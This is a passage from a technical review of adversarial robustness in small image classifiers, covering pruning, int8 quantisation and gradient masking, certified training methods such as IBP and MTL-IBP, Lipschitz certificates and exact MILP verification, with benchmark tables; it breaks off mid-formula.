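Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only 9 of the papers had used AutoAttack. They then obtained working code for 11 methods and used it to prune ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on every test image.

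The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 with unstructured pruning. Clean accuracy is listed first. Pruning 90%, 95% and 99% of the weights leaves about 1.1 million, 0.56 million and 0.11 million.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 79.1 / 44.4 | 80.5 / 43.7 | 79.3 / 42.6 | 71.2 / 37.2 |
| HYDRA | 79.3 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 43.3 | 76.2 / 42.5 | 72.2 / 38.8 |
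| PwoA, which retrains by distillation | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.3 / 45.4 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 76.3 / 29.0 |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.7 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 46.1 | 75.4 / 42.0 |
| HARP | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 45.7 | 83.1 / 45.5 |

Piras and colleagues suspect that HARP and FlyingBird lead because both choose a separate pruning rate for each layer, and their own test supports this. With 99% of weights removed, pruning the smallest weights at the same rate in every layer gave 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Varying the rate by layer, using a formula that takes little compute, raised that to 37.0%, about as good as ADMM.

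HARP's result is the best evidence that a network with very few weights can be usefully robust. Its pruned network has 0.11 million weights and scores within a point of the 2.2-million-weight MobileNetV2 that Zi and colleagues trained with PGD. It still scores four points below its own unpruned version, and none of the pruned networks reaches the 50.2% of Zi and colleagues' distilled MobileNetV2. PwoA retrains the pruned network with the unpruned one as its teacher, yet it lost the most at 99% pruning, so distillation does not always restore the robustness that pruning removes.

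Pruning sometimes improved robustness on SVHN. The accuracy of HARP's ResNet-18 under AutoAttack rose from 42.1% to 45.4% after 90% of its weights were removed, and Sehwag and colleagues saw a WideResNet-28-4 rise from 60.1% to 62.8% under PGD. Reduced overfitting is a plausible cause. On CIFAR-10, pruning made both networks less robust.

Piras and colleagues also found that earlier papers' PGD figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than their own AutoAttack results. The two tests usually differ by about three points, and the compared networks come from separate training runs. For HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90%, the original paper reported 49.5%, while the retest, which used AutoAttack and left out the additional training images, found 43.8%.

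The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Of the three best methods, HARP was the most robust to small changes, FlyingBird was usually the most robust near 8/255, and HYDRA was the most robust to larger changes. A developer who expects a different attacker from the benchmark's should test at the budget that attacker is likely to use.

### What a deleted weight saves

These studies count deleted weights, which is an imperfect guide to memory, speed and energy use on a chip. Scattered zeros save storage only if the device also records where they are. For example, if a network has one million one-byte weights and 90% are deleted, the remaining weights need 100,000 bytes and a simple map with one bit per original position needs 125,000. The file therefore shrinks by a factor of about 4.4, not 10.

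Speed gains are smaller still. Piras and colleagues explain that scattered zeros speed up ordinary hardware only a little, and that exploiting them fully takes special hardware. Pruning also leaves the intermediate results that fill a microcontroller's working memory the same size, unless it removes whole filters.

Structured pruning reduces the arithmetic on any chip, but it usually loses more robustness than unstructured pruning. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of VGG-16, accuracy under PGD dropped from 51% to 38.0% with their method and to 34.7% when they chose the filters by weight size. Later methods do better. In the AutoAttack benchmark, TwinRep kept 44.3% accuracy on ResNet-18 at a 90% pruning rate, while the other three structured methods kept between 28.6% and 41.6%. TwinRep was the only method that did at least as well with structured pruning as with unstructured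 pruning at that rate on CIFAR-10.

### Eight-bit weights and the attacker's gradient

Quantisation stores each number as a small integer q, together with a scale S and a zero point Z that a whole group of numbers shares:

real value ≈ S · (q − Z)

Storing the weights as 8-bit integers (int8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers cuts their size to a quarter and allows the chip to use integer arithmetic. The device also rounds the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer.

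Rounding could defend a network by removing small changes. If the rounding step is s and an attacker shifts an activation by d, the rounded activation shifts by between d − s and d + s. A shift smaller than one step may therefore vanish or grow into a full step. Rounding the input to 8 bits gives no protection to an ordinary photograph, whose pixel values are already 8-bit integers.

Rounding does distort gradients. In the earlier two-input classifier, with score 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, rounding the weights to int8 with a scale of 4/127 turns the weight 4 into the integer 127 and −2 into −64, which stands for −2.016. If the device also rounds the score to the nearest 0.1, the score at the input (0.50, 0.60) goes from 0.291 to 0.3. An attacker who raises x₁ by 0.001 still sees 0.3 and estimates a gradient of zero.

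An attacker who has the model file does not need to probe the output, because the file contains the scales the device needs to run the network. Multiplying the stored integers by the scale gives weights of 4 and −2.016, so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ to reduce the score. With a budget of 0.06, the input becomes (0.44, 0.66) and the score falls to −0.070, which rounds to −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

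An attacker can build a smooth copy of an int8 network layer by layer. Apart from rounding and clipping, an int8 layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as an ordinary layer does. Its weights are S·(q − Z), where q is the stored integer, S is the scale and Z is the zero point. Athalye and colleagues' workaround for rounding therefore applies, and the attacker can check every candidate input on the integer network. The number of bits affects how closely the smooth copy matches the real network, but it does not remove the information the attacker needs to build the copy.

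### David and Goliath: three networks for microcontrollers

Several researchers have nevertheless reported that low precision adds robustness. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, cite a geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues in which the average distance to the decision boundary grows as weight precision falls. They also cite Bernhard and colleagues, who attributed part of the effect, less reassuringly, to rounded activations, which can make estimated gradients vanish or explode. Rounding the weights alone did not do this.

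Costa and Pinto ran the broadest test at microcontroller scale. They used three image classifiers:

- a ResNet-8 for CIFAR-10;
- a DS-CNN, a compact network that filters each channel separately, which detects whether a person is in a 96-by-96-pixel picture;
- another DS-CNN, which recognises coffee-plant diseases from a set of 1,747 images.

Each network was quantised to 16 and 8 bits after training, in the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a standard package for running networks on microcontrollers. The experiments then used ten attacks. Six, including PGD and AutoAttack, use gradients. The other four need only the network's class probabilities or its predicted class.

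Without any attack, int8 quantisation lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Direct attacks on the int8 networks often failed, and Costa and Pinto conclude that int8 networks are generally more robust, but their ResNet-8 results undermine that conclusion. The table shows accuracy under attack. For the last column, they made the altered images on the floating-point version and gave them to the int8 network.

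| Attack | Floating-point network | Int8, attacked directly | Int8, attacked through the floating-point copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates gradients by probing | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, per-pixel version | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

ZOO did not change any pixels in its direct attack on the int8 network, because its small probes disappeared in the rounding. The gradient-free Square Attack failed on 82% of the images, but adversarial versions made on the floating-point network then fooled the int8 network on most of these. Costa and Pinto recognise this as gradient masking. It also casts doubt on their estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, which sees only the final answer, needed changes about seven times as large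 on the int8 network as on the floating-point one (an average length of 1.38 against 0.19). But AutoAttack's images, with an average change of 0.17, reduced the int8 network's accuracy to 9.8%, so the boundary must be close to most images and the Boundary Attack did not find it.

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images end up just across the floating-point network's decision boundary, and slight rounding differences in the int8 model can move them back to the correct side. An attacker with the int8 model would check for this and make the change slightly larger.

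Costa and Pinto attacked their int8 networks only with adversarial images transferred from the floating-point network. They give their white-box attacker the scales and zero points, but argue that the exact gradient is impossible to calculate in this format. An approximate gradient is enough for an attack, however, and checking each step on the integer network could only strengthen it. Their figures for int8 networks are therefore upper limits on robustness.

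The paper reports one measurement against a smooth copy, made by converting the int8 and int16 networks back to floating point. For two of the three tasks, the copy's gradients were at right angles to the original network's. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because the 16-bit ResNet-8 is almost the same function as the original, with 88.2% accuracy against 88.3%, and AutoAttack's images fooled the two about equally well. A fault in the conversion seems at least as likely as a real difference in gradient direction.

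### Defences on the same three networks

Costa and Pinto also tried six defences. Four change the training: PGD adversarial training, two variants of it, and an older form of distillation. The other two clean up the input before it reaches the network. Because their format does not allow training on the quantised network, they trained in floating point and quantised afterwards.

Quantising a defended network did little harm. PGD training left the int8 ResNet-8 with 81.8% clean accuracy, 0.4 points below its floating-point version. Whenever a defence worked in floating point, it also worked in int8. The training itself reduced accuracy more, by an amount that varied by task. The int8 person detector fell from 91.0% to 78.5%, a large drop for a yes-or-no classifier, while the coffee classifier lost only a point.

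It is harder to tell from the results how much the training helped. On transferred AutoAttack images, the PGD-trained ResNet-8 was 69.3% accurate in floating point and 73.2% in int8. These scores are not comparable with the 45% to 50% reported elsewhere for much larger networks, because Costa and Pinto set each attack just strong enough to bring the undefended network's accuracy below chance. AutoAttack changed the images used against the undefended ResNet-8 by less than one brightness level per colour value on average, so its budget was probably about an eighth of the usual 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack made changes of about three levels and reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 2.0% in floating point and 18.0% in int8.

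The defended ResNet-8 also had a clean accuracy of 82%, whereas Ye and colleagues' network of 0.18 million parameters, about twice its size, reached only 71% after training at 8/255. The ResNet-8 therefore probably trained against a weaker attack or on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Its results are weak evidence of how a microcontroller network would perform at the standard budget, and Ye and colleagues' two narrowest networks are better evidence.

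Costa and Pinto tested two defences that clean the input, which scored well against small changes to the image and failed against larger ones. The tests used only images made to attack the undefended network, so the good scores do not apply to a white-box attacker, who would compute gradients through the cleaning step too. One of the defences, Pixel Defend, runs a generative network before the classifier, and even on the researchers' hardware it was too heavy for anything but the 32-by-32-pixel images.

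### Several reductions at once

Developers often prune and quantise the same network. Sehwag and colleagues found that storing their pruned networks in 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even with 99% of the connections removed. In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied quantisation, pruning and clustering, which makes groups of weights share one value, to adversarially trained models and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The reductions generally lowered robustness, but combining them was no worse than using one alone, and some improved resistance to small changes to the input. Rounding could produce this improvement by hiding weak signals from an attack, so the result needs a test with a smooth copy of the network before a developer relies on it.

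Another approach is to simulate the network's final precision during training. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does this with ternary weights, which take only three values and so fit in two bits each. It also adds a layer-by-layer penalty on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A small input change δ moves the outputs by about J·δ, so a smaller Jacobian makes the network less sensitive. Unlike PGD training, the penalty uses only the derivatives at the training inputs, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move an input well beyond the region where those derivatives predict the outputs accurately.

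On CIFAR-10 and on short recordings of spoken commands, the ternary network did better on average than two other compact designs, Quanos under white-box attacks and the benchmark DS-CNN under black-box ones. An average over attacks can hide how well the strongest attack works. Ternary networks also round more coarsely than int8 ones, so the risk of gradient masking is probably greater.

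## Certified training of small networks

All the robust accuracies so far come from attacks, so each is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the classifier's answer. *LiST* (2026), a paper on networks with limited sensitivity, calls the two measures complementary because true robust accuracy must lie between them.

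### What a certificate covers

An attacker who owns the device can keep attacking for years, with methods invented after the classifier's release, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the classifier will resist them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still read correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same perturbation limit that made the network answer "two".

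To certify an input x with correct class y, a verifier must show that the score of y stays ahead of every other score:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ f_y(x + δ) − f_i(x + δ) ] > 0 for every class i ≠ y

Complete solvers try to find this minimum exactly, but the problem is NP-hard, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute a lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, the certificate holds. If it is negative, the input may still be robust, but the method has failed to prove it.

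Each certificate covers one input and one perturbation budget. A certified accuracy of 60% suggests that about 60% of new inputs of the same kind would also have certificates, but a malware author can choose a starting file from the other 40%. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so a certificate for that budget doesn't cover it.

If the certificate takes little computation, the device can also produce one for each input it receives, without knowing the correct label. The certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of that input. If an attacker made the input by changing an original by at most ε, the classifier would have given the original the same answer. The device can refuse to act on inputs it cannot certify, although an attacker can then force refusals.

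### Carrying an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a cheap way to get a certificate. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain it under every permitted change. An interval has a centre μ and a radius r, and at the input these are the pixel value and ε. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues compute

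μ_out = W · μ_in + b

r_out = |W| · r_in

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much work as two forward passes.

An example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the second computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.5, and a positive score means "safe". At the input (0.60, 0.40) the score is 0.30.

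| Quantity | Value at the input | Interval for ε = 0.05 | Interval for ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| x₂ | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| First neuron | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Second neuron | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Score according to IBP | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| True range of the score | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

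With a budget of 0.05, the lowest possible score is positive, so the input is certified. With a budget of 0.10, interval bound propagation (IBP) fails to certify the input, although no permitted change makes the score negative. Its lower bound combines the smallest value of the first neuron with the largest value of the second, but no single input produces both because the first requires a low x₁ and the second requires a high x₁.

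The rule for ReLU works for any function that never decreases, including rounding. To certify a quantised network, the verifier can therefore round both ends of each interval. Rounding leaves an attack without a useful gradient, but the verifier does not use gradients to compute these bounds.

### Depth and the pressure on the weights

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives looser bounds at every layer. For example, a layer that maps (a, b) to ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) gives back the original pair when applied twice, so a stack of 20 such layers returns its input unchanged. IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer, so after 20 layers its interval is 1,024 times too wide.

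Gowal and colleagues train on the bound itself. They build a set of worst-case scores by taking the lower end of the interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class. The loss is

κ · ℓ(ordinary scores, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores, y)

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Since r grows with the absolute weights, the second term pushes them towards zero. It also favours weights that do not cancel each other. In the example above, the score equals 2x₂ − 0.5 throughout the larger box, and a network that computed this with one neuron would have an exact interval. Training can therefore make the bounds tight, but only by restricting the network to functions whose intervals stay narrow, and those functions are often less accurate.

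*CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), measures the effect as the ratio of the radius of the best possible bounds to the IBP radius. In the example the ratio is 0.5. Networks trained for large budgets have much higher ratios than those trained for small budgets. At small budgets, the networks with the best certified accuracy have ratios near zero, so constraining the weights less gives better results.

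A network that ignores its input has intervals of zero width, so all its answers are certified, right or wrong. To avoid this, Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ to 0.5 and raise ε to its full value. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary. IBP takes modestly more computation than ordinary training. One pass through the MNIST training data took their smallest network 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training.

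The IBP bound takes little compute and works well on the resulting networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of the test images and an exact solver certified 32.0%. At 2/255, IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the intermediate layers but bounds the final scores with linear functions of the inputs. In the two-neuron example, the two x₁ terms cancel and the bound at ε = 0.10 is exact. CROWN-IBP takes about twice as much computation per training step as IBP. In CTBENCH, it certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for IBP, but only 32.6% at 8/255, compared with 35.3% for IBP.

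Jovanović and colleagues studied this paradox in 2022 and, according to Mao and colleagues, attributed it to a loss that is discontinuous and sensitive to small changes in the weights. CROWN's lower line for a ReLU shows how a jump can arise. Under the usual rule, the line is y = 0 when the input ranges from −1.01 to 1. If the range shifts to −1 to 1.01, the line becomes y = x, and its value at the left end falls from 0 to −1. A tiny weight update can therefore change this bound abruptly. In this example, the ends of an interval would move by only 0.01, so the looser interval bound gives the optimiser a smoother surface to follow.

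Later methods therefore keep IBP but reduce its effect on training. SABR (2023) runs a PGD attack to find an input with high loss, then propagates a small box around that input instead of the whole perturbation region. In CTBENCH, the box has a tenth of the full radius for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255. Smaller boxes accumulate less approximation error and constrain the weights less. However, the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse input may lie outside the box, so the developer has to prove robustness after training.

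TAPS, also from 2023, splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs PGD on the second, within the box that the intervals produce. Intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. Training is slow because the method attacks each class separately. It took about 31 hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with about 3 hours for IBP.

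De Palma and colleagues showed in 2024 that a weighted average is enough. Their MTL-IBP loss is

(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

where L_PGD is the loss on attacked inputs and L_IBP the loss on the worst-case scores. A related loss, CC-IBP, averages the score differences before computing the loss. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP. The best value in CTBENCH was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so the best network for the small budget came from a loss that was 99% adversarial training.

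SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP all take longer to train than IBP, and their networks need stronger verifiers. The next table shows how many CIFAR-10 test images Mao and colleagues could certify at 2/255 with each of three verifiers. The complete solver had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by a complete solver |
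|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| TAPS | 74.4% | 28.2% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

A phone could certify its own inputs with the IBP-trained network, since two forward passes are enough for almost every input that can be certified. The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, but a phone could not certify inputs with it, because checking the 10,000 test images took about 75 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

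### Certified and adversarially trained networks compared

All the networks in the following table are CNN7, a plain network with seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters, which makes it about the size of ResNet-18. Each entry gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, in that order, as Mao and colleagues measured them. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training.

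| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 99.5 / ≈0 / 99.0 | 99.4 / ≈0 / 93.8 | 88.7 / ≈0 / 72.4 | 78.7 / ≈0 / 35.9 |
| EDAC | 99.6 / ≈0 / 99.0 | 99.5 / ≈0 / 95.0 | 89.2 / ≈0 / 72.4 | 79.0 / ≈0 / 42.5 |
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 / 94.3 | 67.5 / 56.0 / 56.1 | 48.5 / 35.3 / 35.5 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 / 94.3 | 67.6 / 57.1 / 57.3 | 48.3 / 32.6 / 32.8 |
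| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 / 98.5 | 98.7 / 93.7 / 94.5 | 77.9 / 63.6 / 65.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 / 36.1 |
| TAPS | 99.2 / 98.5 / 98.6 | 98.6 / 94.0 / 94.7 | 74.4 / 61.3 / 62.6 | 50.0 / 35.3 / 35.7 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 / 94.6 | 78.8 / 64.4 / 67.7 | 54.3 / 35.4 / 36.0 |

The zeros for adversarial training come from ten images per network, none of which the solver could certify in time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tried 500 images on similar networks and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These figures reflect the limits of the solvers, since the networks may well be robust on many of the images even though nobody can prove it in reasonable time.

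On handwritten digits, certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network loses about 10 points of clean accuracy and 5 points under attack relative to PGD training. At 8/255, it loses 24 points of clean accuracy and misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered images.

The comparison also makes certified training at 8/255 look better than it is, because CNN7 is a poor design for adversarial training. The ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained with TRADES has almost the same number of parameters and reaches 81.9% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack. A developer who chooses the MTL-IBP network instead loses 28 points of clean accuracy and 13 points under attack, but gains proofs on 35% of the images. That choice makes sense only where a wrong answer has serious consequences and the device can safely refuse most inputs.

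### Results from 2026

De Palma and a second group both used adversarially trained teachers to improve certified networks. The teacher and student are both CNN7, so the aim is to train the network better, not to make it smaller. De Palma trains the student with CC-IBP while making its internal activations resemble the teacher's. At 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy barely changed.

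Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the PGD part of MTL-IBP with the distillation loss of ARD. Their AD-CERT networks reach 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, the best results among ReLU networks in their comparison. The teacher makes the adversarial half of the loss less demanding, because matching its probabilities never requires an infinitely large margin between classes, but it plays no part in the proof.

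Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen by less than four points since Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% in 2018, while at 2/255 it has risen by about 15 points. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, suggest that part of the apparent progress came from poorly tuned older methods. They gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP 300 tuning trials each on every benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, every method produced some of the best trade-offs overall, and the differences were modest. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead.

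Researchers in this field often choose settings by their results on the test images. When one study chose them on separate images instead, every method did worse on the test set. Each certificate is still a proof for its own image, but published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the same methods would achieve on new images.

### Certificates from a limit on sensitivity

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the scores can change. If each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, an attacker with budget ε can lower the correct score by at most Lε and raise another by at most Lε. The answer is therefore safe if

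(highest score) − (second-highest score) > 2Lε

The developer computes L once, before release. The device then runs the network as usual, does one subtraction, and compares the result with a fixed threshold. This takes even less computation than IBP.

For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L, but it can be far larger than L. Many designs therefore fix every layer's constant at 1, for example by using orthogonal weight matrices, which never stretch a vector. The layer in the earlier depth example is orthogonal, so a stack of 20 has a constant of exactly 1 for Euclidean distance. This certificate therefore does not loosen with depth as the interval did.

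Under the per-pixel limit, the same layer has a constant of √2, and the advantage disappears. De Palma notes that Lipschitz certificates work best for Euclidean budgets, which limit the total length of the change. Covering a per-pixel limit with a Euclidean certificate requires a large budget. If every value in a 32-by-32 colour image changes by 8/255, the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

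SortNet, a special architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, is an exception to the pattern. Melis and colleagues list it with 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That certified accuracy is about 4.6 points higher than their own ReLU network's, but at 2/255 SortNet is 8 points behind. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

Recent Lipschitz networks improve with scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz models at a Euclidean budget of 1. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can change each pixel by only about two thirds of a brightness level. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, reports that training on generated images also helps,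 by up to 8 points. The gain is about 5% for each doubling of the training set.

Far smaller networks can be certified too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) includes a network that classifies handwritten letters and digits into 62 classes and has about 0.65 million weights, judging by its layer sizes. Its certified accuracy is about 75% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The paper addresses the gap between the usual proof, which assumes exact arithmetic, and the rounded arithmetic that any device uses. A Lipschitz certificate for a floating-point network also does not carry over to its int8 version unless the developer adds an allowance for the rounding.

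### Does small size help?

A small network is easier to verify because a complete solver has fewer neurons to examine. It will not necessarily have higher certified accuracy, which also depends on how much the network can learn while certified training constrains its weights.

Adding layers widens interval bounds much faster than adding units to each layer. If a unit has n incoming weights, drawn at random with the usual standard deviation of 1/√n, their absolute values add up to about 0.8 · √n. Ignoring the ReLUs, each layer of 128 units then multiplies the interval radius by about 9 before training starts, and eight such layers multiply it by about 44 million. Four layers of 181 units contain about the same number of weights but multiply the radius by only about 13,000. Certified training normally starts from specially scaled weights to prevent this growth, but the comparison still favours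 a shallow, wide network over a deep, narrow one of the same size. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mao, Müller and others that proposed shallow, wide networks for training based on interval bound propagation (IBP).

Extra capacity also appears to help, though modestly on easy data. On MNIST at 0.3, a smaller five-layer network trained with IBP failed to certify 771 of the 10,000 test images, and CNN7 failed on 620. Both networks failed on 526 of the same images, about two thirds of the smaller network's failures. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 48. CNN7 certifies the other 245 images that the smaller network fails on, but fails on 94 that the smaller network certifies.

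On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, large certified networks may not use their full capacity. Certified training tends to switch neurons off permanently, since a ReLU that always outputs zero has an interval of zero width. Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training could keep more neurons active at this budget, but none of the certified methods could. This may explain why so many methods end up near 35%. It also suggests that a network somewhat smaller than CNN7 would lose little in this setting, although testing this would require varying width directly.

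On harder data, networks small enough for a phone have certified accuracy far too low to be useful. Gowal and colleagues trained an 8-million-parameter WideResNet on ImageNet images downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels. At a budget of only 1/255, it had 16.0% clean accuracy and 6.1% certified accuracy. With adversarial training, the same architecture had 48.5% clean accuracy and 30.0% accuracy under a PGD attack.

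The preference for shallow networks in certified training also conflicts with the advice for adversarial training, where Huang, Lu and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust for the same amount of arithmetic. A developer who trains one small architecture both ways to decide whether certificates are worth having will therefore put one method at a disadvantage.

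## Exact verification of small and binarised networks

Given enough time, an exact verifier, also called a complete solver, can decide the inputs that quickly computed bounds leave undecided. For one input and one perturbation budget, it returns either a proof that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer or a permitted change that does, called a counterexample. If it reaches its time limit first, it returns neither.

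Counterexamples narrow the range in which true robust accuracy can lie. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a small classifier for handwritten digits, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3. It kept 92% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. An exact verifier proved 81% of the test images robust and ran out of time on about 1%. True robust accuracy is therefore at most about 82%, and PGD missed a harmful change for roughly one image in ten.

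### Turning a ReLU into a yes-or-no choice

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. A network of ReLUs is linear as long as none of them switches between these states, so the switches make verification difficult.

The verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each ReLU's input over all permitted changes, for example with interval arithmetic. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always active and the verifier can delete it. If u is at most zero, the output is always zero. Xiao and colleagues call ReLUs of both kinds stable. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the verifier describes its output z with a new variable s that can only be 0 or 1:

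z ≥ 0

z ≥ a

z ≤ u · s

z ≤ a − l · (1 − s)

When s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal a. When s is 0, the first and third force z to be zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, can search for the smallest lead of the correct class over any other. A positive minimum proves that no input in the searched set is misclassified. If the minimum is negative, the solver also returns the misclassified input that produces it. Xiao and colleagues used a verifier of this type by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake.

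The two-neuron network used earlier to explain interval bounds shows the effect of s. It computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and a positive score means "safe". At the input (0.60, 0.40), with a budget of 0.14, the first neuron is stable because x₁ + x₂ is always positive. The second is unstable because x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48.

| Calculation | Lowest score it allows |
|---|---|
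| Interval bounds | −0.26 |
| The four constraints, with s allowed any value from 0 to 1 | −0.02 |
| s = 0 (second neuron inactive) | 0.42 |
| s = 1 (second neuron active) | 0.02 |

If s can take fractional values, the solver can set it to one half, which is not a real state of the neuron, and the bound is too low to prove robustness. Checking the two real states separately gives a minimum score of 0.02, so the input is robust. With a budget of 0.16, the solver finds a counterexample at (0.60, 0.24), where the score is −0.02.

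Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2^k cases. According to Xiao and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general verification problem is NP-complete. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

### Training for easy verification

Xiao and colleagues' small digit network has two convolutional layers, one hidden layer of 100 units and, by its layer sizes, about 0.17 million parameters. After plain adversarial training with a budget of 0.1, the verifier could prove the network robust on only 19 of the first 100 test images, even with an hour per image. Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, deleted the weights closest to zero, and removed ReLUs that almost never switched during training. With these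 changes, the verifier proved the network robust on 91.6% of test images with two minutes per image. The average solving time fell from about 50 minutes to 6 seconds, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Xiao and colleagues report that adversarial training already pushes many weights towards zero, but Ye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero. The two results come from different networks. Regardless, adversarial training alone did not make the digit network easy to verify.

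The main contribution of Xiao and colleagues is a penalty for unstable ReLUs, called RS loss, which they add to the training loss for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + u · l)

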